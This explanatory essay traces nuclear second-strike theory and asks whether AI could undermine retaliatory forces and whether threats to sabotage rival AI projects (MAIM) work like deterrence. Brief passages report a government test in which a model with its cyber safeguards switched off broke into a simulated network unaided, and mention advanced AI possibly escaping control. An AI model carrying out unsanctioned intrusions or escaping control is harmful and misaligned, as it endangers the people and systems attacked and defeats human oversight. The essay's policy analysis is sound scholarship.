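# Second-strike capability and whether AI deterrence has an analogue

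## What is a second-strike capability, and why does it make deterrence stable?

A second-strike capability, also called assured retaliation, is a nuclear-armed state's ability to absorb a surprise attack on its forces and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) exists when two opponents both have this capability against each other. American strategists developed the idea of second-strike capability between 1946 and about 1960, and it remains the usual explanation of why two hostile states with large nuclear arsenals might not attack each other. It now also features in debates about whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces and whether states could deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, as in the 2025 proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

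A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. It is an ambitious form of counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities. Deterrence, the effort to persuade an opponent not to act, comes in two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. For example, a country that could shoot down every incoming bomber would deter air raids by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the opponent after the act, whether or not the act succeeds. Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on punishment, because nobody has found a dependable way to defend cities against a large nuclear attack. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war.

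### From guaranteed retaliation to the "delicate balance"

The strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), his essay in *The Absolute Weapon*, that the atomic bomb favoured the aggressor only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. He was replying to a view held by many of the scientists who built the bomb, who thought of it as an aggressor's weapon. Robert Oppenheimer had called surprise and terror intrinsic to it. Brodie reasoned that a state would gain very little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. The first step in any American security programme was therefore to guarantee the possibility of retaliation in kind. The military establishment had existed chiefly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

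Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attacker, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance: "The prediction is more important than the fact." He also thought a country needed more than the bomb to be able to retaliate. He wanted a separate retaliatory force on widely scattered reservations, with its weapons underground, its own communications, and a commander who could act if the national leadership was dead.

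*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), by Albert Wohlstetter, disputed many writers' assumption that a stalemate had followed automatically once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, had spent years studying the vulnerability of bombers. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), he and Hoffman had already concluded that the defences then planned for American bombers would fail entirely against missiles that arrived without warning.

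Wohlstetter wrote in 1958 that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads. Wohlstetter pointed out that Rovere was counting the bombers before the attack. Even if each bomber sat in its own shelter, and the shelter could survive anything short of being inside the bomb's crater, the bomber's chance of surviving the huge strike aimed at it would be about one in a million.

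Matching the enemy's arsenal fails for the same reason. One outdated bomb can destroy many modern aircraft parked together, so adding aircraft to the same field mostly gives the attacker more to destroy. Wohlstetter applied this point to Thor and Jupiter, the medium-range missiles the United States was about to station in Europe as its visible answer to Soviet rockets. They would be within easy reach of Soviet weapons and would probably not survive a surprise attack, but they would still be useful for launching one. He thought this combination was more likely to provoke a war than to deter it.

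### What a retaliating force must get through

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory system has to clear, and insisted that it must clear all of them.

| Hurdle | A difficulty he gave | Term in the formula below |
|---|---|---|
| Operate in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents | Missiles on trucks would alarm the countries whose roads they used | Weapons held |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on alert do badly against missiles launched from the sea | Share surviving |
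| Decide to retaliate and transmit the order | The enemy may jam radio links or destroy communication centres | Chance that command still works |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most American bombers needed overseas bases or tankers | Share getting through |
| Penetrate air and missile defences | Small missiles carry fewer decoys | Share getting through |
| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | Blast shelters could raise the weapons needed for one city from 5 to about 60 | Share getting through |

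A single formula condenses the list:

**expected retaliation = weapons held × share surviving × chance that command still works × share getting through**

This simplification gives an average, treats the terms as independent, and includes the effect of shelters in the last term, although strictly they reduce the damage done by each weapon that arrives. But it preserves the main point that the terms multiply, so if any one of them is near zero, the others hardly matter.

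An invented example shows how much depends on the second term. Suppose a country has 100 bombers and its enemy sends 20 warheads, each 80% likely to destroy its target. If the bombers are split evenly among ten airfields, the attacker can send two warheads to each. An airfield survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so on average 4 of the 100 bombers survive. But the bombers at each airfield survive or are destroyed together, so the chance that all 100 are lost is 0.96¹⁰, or about two in three. If the same bombers are in 100 separate shelters, far enough apart that one warhead can destroy only one bomber, the 20 warheads destroy about 16 and leave 84.

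Buying another 100 bombers and parking them on the same ten airfields would raise the expected number of survivors from 4 to 8. Spreading the original 100 among separate shelters would raise it to 84, and the attacker would need 200 warheads to bring it back down to 4. If command has a 90% chance of working and half the surviving bombers get through, the expected retaliation is about 38 bombers when the original 100 are in shelters and about 2 when they are on the airfields. But if the attack also reduces command's chance of working to 10%, the expected retaliation from the shelters falls to about 4 bombers.

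Dispersal was harder than the example suggests. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting equipment cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while the missile that might destroy it on an unprotected base cost about 16 million. He expected dispersal alone to be useful only for a short time, because the enemy could add warheads for much less than the defender paid for new bases.

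### How the fear of surprise attack feeds on itself

Vulnerable forces are dangerous even when nobody wants a war. Wohlstetter compared two countries to gunfighters in a Western duel if each could disarm the other, because shooting first is a gunfighter's only reasonable hope of surviving. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), asked whether two rational opponents could be trapped like this, and he developed the answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, even if the other would do so only out of the same fear.

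Schelling's model needs only a little algebra. Give peace a value of 1 to each side and a war that both start at once a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, with *h* less than 1, so both prefer peace. Let *p* be the probability that the opponent will attack anyway, through accident, error or irrationality. Then:

- waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*;
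- attacking is worth (1 − *p*)*h*.

Waiting is better than striking first as long as *p*, the chance of being attacked, is less than 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a surprise attack. If *h* is 0.5, the figure Schelling used, a government waits until it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If *h* is 0.9, a risk just above one in ten is enough to make it strike. Once one side has reason to strike, the other can see this and has reason to strike as well.

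The result is all or nothing. Below the threshold, two coolly calculating players stay at peace, and worrying about each other's worries adds nothing to the danger. For the fear to build by degrees, Schelling found, something else has to be present, such as plain nervousness or an unreliable warning system. Warning systems err in two directions. Operators can mistake bombers for seagulls, or seagulls for bombers, and with given equipment they can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. The spiral then runs as follows:

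1. Country A's bombers would not survive an attack on the ground, so A must launch them on warning.
2. A comes to think an attack more likely and decides to act on weaker evidence. Its chance of launching at seagulls goes up.
3. Country B, whose bombers are just as exposed, sees that A is now more likely to attack by mistake. B also decides to act on weaker evidence.
4. A now faces a more dangerous B than before and lowers its standard again.

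Depending on how strongly each side reacts, this either settles at a level of risk that neither wanted or keeps growing until somebody attacks.

Secure forces stop the process at the first step. A country whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to launch them on a radar signal. It can wait until bombs have fallen, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to fear a mistaken launch. Surprise also becomes less valuable. If striking first leaves the attacker no better off than a war both sides start together, *h* is zero, and waiting is better unless the other side is certain to attack.

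Both sides' forces have to be secure. If only one side's are, the other still has reason to panic, which endangers everyone. Schelling therefore thought that the United States, if it had no intention of striking first, should usually want Soviet retaliatory forces to be safe and the Soviet government to know it. He also drew conclusions that run against ordinary intuitions about disarmament. An accurate weapon that can destroy missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, which a weapon that can hit only cities does not. Larger arsenals can also be safer than small ones. If a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one, an attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles to push an arsenal of 200 below that level. It needs more than 800 against an arsenal of 400, and more than 2,400 against an arsenal of 800.

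This argument concerns pre-emption, an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. The threat of secure retaliation also discourages preventive attacks by making them ruinous, but only once the rival has a secure force.

### Submarines, mobile launchers and the ABM Treaty

The practical task was to protect the force without relying on warning. According to estimates in Wohlstetter's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air Force Magazine, 1960), radar would detect land-based missiles 13 to 16 minutes before they hit the United States and at most two minutes before they hit many overseas bases. He thought no government should decide to fight a world war on such evidence in so little time. He recommended mobility, concealment, very strong shelters and dispersal.

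Missile submarines move and hide, and an attacker cannot aim at a launcher whose position it does not know. Missiles on trucks or trains apply the same principle on land. Polaris, the first American type of missile submarine, was in development when Schelling wrote that he hoped to see adequate numbers of such vessels on both sides. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen warned that mobility was not a complete answer, because an enemy might track a submarine or sink it after its first launch revealed its position. They also argued that the United States should spend much more on command posts and communications that could survive an attack, because a crew needs an order to fire.

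Submarines and mobile launchers raise the share of weapons that survive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty protected the last term in the formula, the share that gets through, by limiting each side's defences. In the basing example, if the attacker's defences could shoot down 30 bombers, they would save little against all 100 but would stop all 4 that survive a strike on ten airfields. City defences of middling quality are therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. Defences around missile sites reduce the advantage of striking first, because they help the retaliatory force survive.

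The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* on 26 May 1972. It confined each country's missile defences to two designated areas, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the agreements. In the preamble, the two governments reasoned that limiting defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The United States withdrew on 13 June 2002 and within days broke ground in Alaska on a test site that the treaty had forbidden, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

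### Did the superpowers accept mutual vulnerability?

The main reason to doubt the theory is that the superpowers spent decades trying to escape the mutual vulnerability that was supposed to keep them safe. The US Navy tracked Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow and large missiles that could threaten American silos. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete.

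Some early deterrence theorists also argued for escaping mutual vulnerability. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted the United States to be able to attack Soviet forces, shelter its own population and search much harder for Soviet weapons, because a war might start by miscalculation and new technology might undo the deterrent. They also argued that no fixed amount of damage deters in all circumstances. The prospect of ten million Soviet dead, which some of their contemporaries thought sufficient, might not deter a country that had lost more than twice that number in the Second World War and recovered. Wohlstetter and Rowen feared that Soviet leaders who expected an American first strike to kill 150 million people might attack first and accept the smaller loss.

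Proponents of MAD can answer that searching for a way to escape mutual vulnerability does not show that one existed. Schelling wrote that the United States had to look for ways of detecting submarines because it could not risk letting the Soviet Union find one first, and that it could look hard while hoping to find nothing. MAD also describes what two arsenals can do to each other, whatever their owners would prefer. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation must be confident of destroying nearly all of the defender's retaliatory forces, whereas the defender, on Brodie's standard, needs only a good chance of hitting back. Some proponents regard attempts to limit damage as harmful in themselves, since an opponent can easily mistake them for preparations to strike first.

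These answers work well against the claim that secure retaliation was an illusion, but less well against the claim that it was never permanent. Governments do not pay for decades of submarine tracking that they are sure will never work, and Wohlstetter himself described deterrence as the product of continuous effort under changing technology. AI-aided counterforce matters as a possibility because a force that is safe from one generation of sensors may be vulnerable to the next.

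### Three features to look for

The nuclear case provides a test for any other arrangement, MAIM included, that someone offers as an equivalent of a second strike:

1. **The force survives the attack.** Whatever does the retaliating must still exist, and still be under command, after the opponent has done its best to destroy it.
2. **It can punish after the attack.** The victim can still impose an unacceptable cost when the first strike has already succeeded in everything else.
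3. **The opponent knows both of these things.** A secret retaliatory force deters nobody. The opponent has to know that the submarines exist and can fire, though it must not know where they are.

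## Could AI let one state destroy another's retaliatory forces?

An attacker can escape retaliation only by pushing one of the last three terms of the retaliation formula close to zero: the share of weapons that survive, the chance that command still works, or the share that gets through. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017, before the current AI boom, that the share of weapons that would survive was already falling. They summarised their case in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*.

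Lieber and Press estimated that in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, better guidance had raised this to about 90%. If warheads succeed or fail independently, firing two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and about two in 2017.

Strategists have known for decades that silos are vulnerable, which is partly why states also put missiles on submarines and trucks. It is less clear whether these forces can still hide. Lieber and Press pointed out that the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but that the United States has since gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. They concluded that strong countries could still protect their forces but that weaker ones would struggle. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise described a growing ability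 to attack mobile nuclear forces.

### What an attacker must do all at once

The fullest case that AI could finish the job comes from Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things that an attacker must achieve together:

1. Stop the victim from launching on warning.
2. Find every missile submarine at sea and destroy them all within minutes.
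3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy the silos, each of which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, more than physics, has prevented this. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large AI lead could then afford huge satellite networks and missile defences while its rival still paid the old prices. Success at one task would also ease the others, since an attacker that can intercept 50 missiles does not have to destroy every launcher. The last requirement might also weaken, because very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that this could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands.

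At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research, development and administration made up 50% to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have 30% to 50% of their present costs. A tenfold saving would therefore also require much cheaper parts and manufacturing, which Pimpale argues would follow. For example, a star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing.

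In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, argue more broadly that superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could produce "superweapons" that end mutual vulnerability. Their argument does not depend on any particular sensor or interceptor, so it is harder to refute but also harder to test. Critics can examine Pimpale's version piece by piece because it relies on known technologies.

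### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and background noise, which commercial shipping is increasing, can mask it. Designers also shape propellers and coat hulls to make submarines as quiet as possible. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide.

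AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that reveal little separately. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field. A moving submarine can leave a surface wake that satellites detect with synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images at night and through cloud. Software could compare these traces with sonar recordings and intercepted messages. Pimpale would add satellites that search the top 200 metres of the ocean with lasers. Because satellites would only glimpse a submarine, he expects underwater drones to track it continuously.

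Each of these methods has limits. Radar can detect a submarine's wake only in certain conditions and only while the submarine is moving, and lasers need clear weather. Most underwater drones cannot operate for long or communicate far without revealing their position. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that sensors could keep track of even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known chokepoints, without advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

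The defender can also respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its submarines in waters it can guard. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put their submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

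For periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, which is Lieber and Press's best evidence that submarines can be tracked. But those submarines were noisy, and they had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to reach the open Atlantic. Although the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike, according to Winter-Levy.

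An attack on a fleet of missile submarines can fail to destroy them all even if it is very likely to destroy each one. If a country has 12 submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 12 is 0.95¹², or 54%. In the other 46% of cases at least one submarine survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. With a 99% chance against each submarine, the attacker destroys all 12 in 89% of cases, which still leaves about a one-in-nine chance of retaliation. To be 95% sure of destroying the whole fleet, it would need a success rate of about 99.6% against each submarine. A country with only one submarine on patrol, the usual British practice, lacks the protection of having several at sea.

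The 12 submarines protect one another in this way only if each one's survival is independent of the others', which would probably no longer be true after a breakthrough in sensing. A technique that exposes one submarine is likely to expose others with the same hull and patrol patterns. In the extreme case, the technique has a 95% chance of working against all 12 and a 5% chance of working against none. Each submarine still faces a 95% risk, and the average number of survivors is still 0.6, but the chance that the attacker destroys the entire fleet rises from 54% to 95%. If the technique fails, the attacker faces all 12 submarines and up to 2,400 warheads. More submarines of the same design would do little to reduce this danger, but a different kind of weapon, such as a truck-mounted missile, would reduce it much more.

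### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China have truck-mounted missiles, which hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and which crews can move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these missiles than to finding submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, Winter-Levy said, and engineers could train image-recognition software on the launchers that China parades through Beijing. The attacker may not need a launcher's exact position. In most public models, it bombards the whole area where the launcher might be, so it would need fewer warheads if software narrowed that area.

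Horowitz's main objection is that a launcher can move while the attacker passes its position to a weapon and the weapon travels there. A truck that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres after half an hour, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, as Pimpale thinks one fired on a low trajectory from a nearby submarine could, the circle shrinks to about 310 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow both areas, but the defender can widen them by making its launchers faster. It can also cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Several of these measures need no advanced AI, so a country that has fallen behind in AI could still use them.

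Surprise would remove much of this protection. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the most feasible attack is one "out of the blue" in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations. The attacker would then have to find only a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the victim could respond. A state can reduce this risk by keeping more launchers and submarines on patrol, but that costs money and exposes more weapons to accidents.

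### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker could target the command system rather than the weapons, by killing the people who can order retaliation or disrupting the networks that carry warnings and orders. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that better accuracy and sensing have made command systems especially vulnerable. AI has advanced most visibly in cyberattack, which could disrupt the command networks.

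In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose builders had reviewed its security and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports rapid progress on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

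These results make it unwise to assume that any ordinary network is safe, but a nuclear command system differs from Zero Energy in several ways. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. States also isolate much of the command system from outside networks, a practice called air-gapping, and Fearon expects them to do so more rigorously as AI improves. Someone can still carry malicious software across the gap on a storage device, as happened with the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The institute's test did not require the model to cross such a gap, or to stay hidden from defenders for months and then disable many different systems just as missiles were about to land.

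American nuclear command alone has more than 150 component systems, including satellites, radars and mobile command posts. Some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if the country appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even after its leaders were dead.

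Fearon adds that disabled communications can be restored, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A cyberattack is therefore most dangerous as a way to delay retaliation. If it delays the response by an hour, the attacker has another hour to hunt for submarines and launchers, which makes it easier to destroy everything at once.

### Stopping the missiles that remain

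Missile defence has to detect a launch, track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in less than half an hour. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop it about 96% of the time if the interceptors fail independently. But the supply would run out after 11 warheads, far fewer than one surviving submarine could launch, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be only about 63%.

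AI could improve tracking software, help sensors distinguish warheads from decoys, and speed up the design of lighter interceptors. Pimpale makes the larger claim that AI could make interceptors cheap enough to deploy about 100,000 of them in orbit. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender gains the cost advantage. That would take a hundredfold reduction, however, and the tenfold saving he forecasts elsewhere in the article would only make the two prices equal.

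Even if an orbiting interceptor cost the same as a missile, defence would cost more than the missiles it was meant to stop, because most interceptors in orbit are in the wrong place at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously, estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Interceptors that target warheads later, as they coast through space, can be wasted on decoys that cost much less than they do.

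The retaliating state can also avoid the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo intended to travel thousands of kilometres underwater. A desperate government might also smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory in advance. A defence on the scale Pimpale describes would take years to build and be hard to hide, so the rival would have time to prepare.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

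Fearon mainly argues that an attack on another state's retaliatory forces would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right on the first attempt. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run, but no government can practise destroying another's nuclear arsenal. It would have to rely on simulations, and AI might improve those without giving anyone a way to check that they were right. Cyberattacks have the same problem, because testing malicious software on a real nuclear command network could look like the start of a war.

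RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon draws on, that AI may help a defender hide its weapons more than it helps an attacker find them. The defender can use AI to design decoys and false signals, so the attacker's software must process data that has been deliberately corrupted. The defender only has to leave a serious possibility that one of the targets is false and the real weapon is somewhere else.

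Geist also makes the stronger claim that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable even for superintelligence. Winter-Levy would not make this claim. An attacker needs only a method that works well enough against a particular enemy's forces, not one that solves every version of the problem. Geist's argument about deception is more convincing because it does not assume such a limit on what computers can do.

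The argument that AI will not erode second-strike capability depends on defenders adapting in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability" if one state turned new capabilities into weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to do this. A rival would have time to notice new satellites and interceptors, but might not notice better software applied to intelligence that the leading country already collects. Retaliatory forces are therefore more likely to fail suddenly because an enemy can find them than because they can no longer penetrate its defences.

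How much of an arsenal must survive to deter an attack is also a political question. Many academic theorists think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as very important. A leader who agrees with that policy might act even if a strike would fall well short of destroying the whole arsenal.

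On present evidence, Fearon's argument is the more convincing one for the United States, Russia and China, which have large or varied forces and the means to adapt. The argument that AI will erode second-strike capability is stronger for countries that depend on a few submarines or a small number of launchers, and for any country that falls far behind in AI without noticing.

### Why belief matters even if it is wrong

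Leaders may fear a disarming strike long before one is possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that governments act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. By Schelling's reasoning, a government that expects to gain more from a first strike will be quicker to launch one. Fearon considers a premeditated strike unlikely, because the risk would be enormous and the gains doubtful. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

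A government that doubts its second strike can restore it in several ways, most of which make accidents or early use more likely. It can build more warheads, which its rivals may match. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on a replacement. A government can also adopt launch on warning, at the risk of launching on a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib discuss still riskier steps, such as giving more people the authority to launch or building systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them.

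Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less reason it has to accept unreliable automation in its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in minutes may want software that detects attacks faster, or uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. He cites Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers, and suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might be tempted too.

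Early-warning software is a particular worry because its designers have almost no real nuclear attacks to train it on and must use simulated ones. In 1983 a Soviet warning system gave a false alarm of an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future officer might trust the machine instead, especially in the early years of a technology, when people tend to overrate it, though he presents this as a prediction that still lacks evidence. Militaries also have strong reasons to keep control of their nuclear weapons, and faster detection could give leaders more time to think. But if he is right, doubt about the second strike increases both the temptation to strike first and the chance of launching by mistake.

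The same doubt gives a lagging state a reason to attack its rival's AI development. Pimpale expects such a state to consider disrupting the rival's chip supply or sabotaging its AI training, but warns that this would work only if the state acted before the rival's lead became too large.

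## Does the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project work like a second strike?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base MAIM on the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. They argue that rivals could not trust its promises of restraint, and would be in danger even if it meant well, because it might lose control of the AI. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would have little reason to try.

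The possible maiming attacks form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state would climb it one step at a time, which gives its rival chances to back down.

The proposal says MAIM is already the default, because frontier AI projects are easy to spy on and sabotage. It also recommends ways to make the situation safer, such as agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance and building data centres far from cities. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticises the proposal for mixing a prediction about what states will do with advice about what they should do. The prediction and the advice need different evidence, since states might well sabotage one another without producing a stable situation.

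The proposal's clearest red line is intelligence recursion. In a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research, giving the example of a huge fleet of fully autonomous AIs engineering the next generation of AI.

### A threat with a deadline

Under MAIM, sabotage has to come before the rival achieves superintelligence, because the proposal assumes that the rival could then dominate everyone else. Mazarr (2026) points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that finished before anyone attacked it could block the attack, which would give it a veto over the other side's threat. A submarine commander can still retaliate a week after the enemy's missiles land, but sabotage may no longer be possible a week after the rival succeeds.

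The means of sabotage would survive a lesser attack. An unnamed defender of MAIM points out in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article that if China damaged an American data centre, American hackers and missiles could still damage a Chinese one. But the prospect of such retaliation discourages maiming attacks and so protects the state that is racing. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

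The ability to sabotage is also harder to advertise than a submarine, because a government that proved it could break into a particular data centre would show the owner what to repair. It can reveal its missiles without this problem, but using them carries the greatest risk of war.

Mazarr argues more broadly that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." He says peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM makes the first strike a standing policy. A defender could answer that MAIM would leave AI projects open to attack just as the ABM Treaty left cities open under MAD. But destroying a dangerous AI project removes a threat to the attacker, which destroying a city does not. By Schelling's reasoning, a weapon that can remove a threat gives its owner a reason to strike first. A maiming attack is therefore closer to counterforce than to retaliation.

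### What the reply to critics concedes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and find that MAIM clearly fails four and may fail the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay contains a response to each point, though it does not go through the list item by item.

| What made MAD work | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Fails: gradual AI progress has no equivalent of a nuclear launch | Recursion is a red line, and ambiguous threats can also deter |
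| Visible attacks | Fails: states can hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge the danger | Data centres are hard to put underground, and inspections could help |
| Identifiable attackers | Fails: AI could imitate another state's methods | Unnecessary: the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it |
| A retaliatory force that survives | Unclear | Unnecessary: MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
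| Retaliation that succeeds | Unclear: developers could rebuild or disperse | Data centres, company security and chip supply chains are all vulnerable |
| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear: advanced AI might escape | This danger gives states another reason to intervene |
| Mutual understanding | Fails so far | Governments will adapt, as they did to MAD |

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that critics are using the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM is pre-emption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and that the parallel with MAD was only a teaching device. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions have often been under strain.

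Sabotaging a project that might give a rival dominance in a year's time would ordinarily count as a preventive attack rather than a pre-emptive one, because the rival is not about to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war. That would make sabotage self-defence, but only if other governments came to share this view, which Hendrycks and Khoja accept is not yet common.

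Treating sabotage as pre-emption rather than retaliation removes the need for attribution and a surviving retaliatory force. It still requires a recognisable red line, the ability to see the rival's work, attacks that succeed, and a rival that expects those attacks. Visibility matters even more than it did under MAD. A government that misses a missile launch will still notice the explosions and can order retaliation, but one that misses a rival's AI breakthrough may lose its only chance to act.

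In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja also give up any claim that MAIM contains a second strike. They hope MAIM will hold off destabilising projects "for some years" until states can move to something easier to verify. They concede that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. They also concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models.

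### How much sabotage would deter?

MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state which gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed, so it might as well try.

In an illustrative example, winning the race is worth 100 to a government, staying out is worth 0, and a failed attempt wastes 10 in investment. The government should race if its chance of success is above about 9%. A second strike that did 1,000 in damage would make racing a loss even if success were certain, but sabotage deters the government only if it pushes the chance of success below about 9%.

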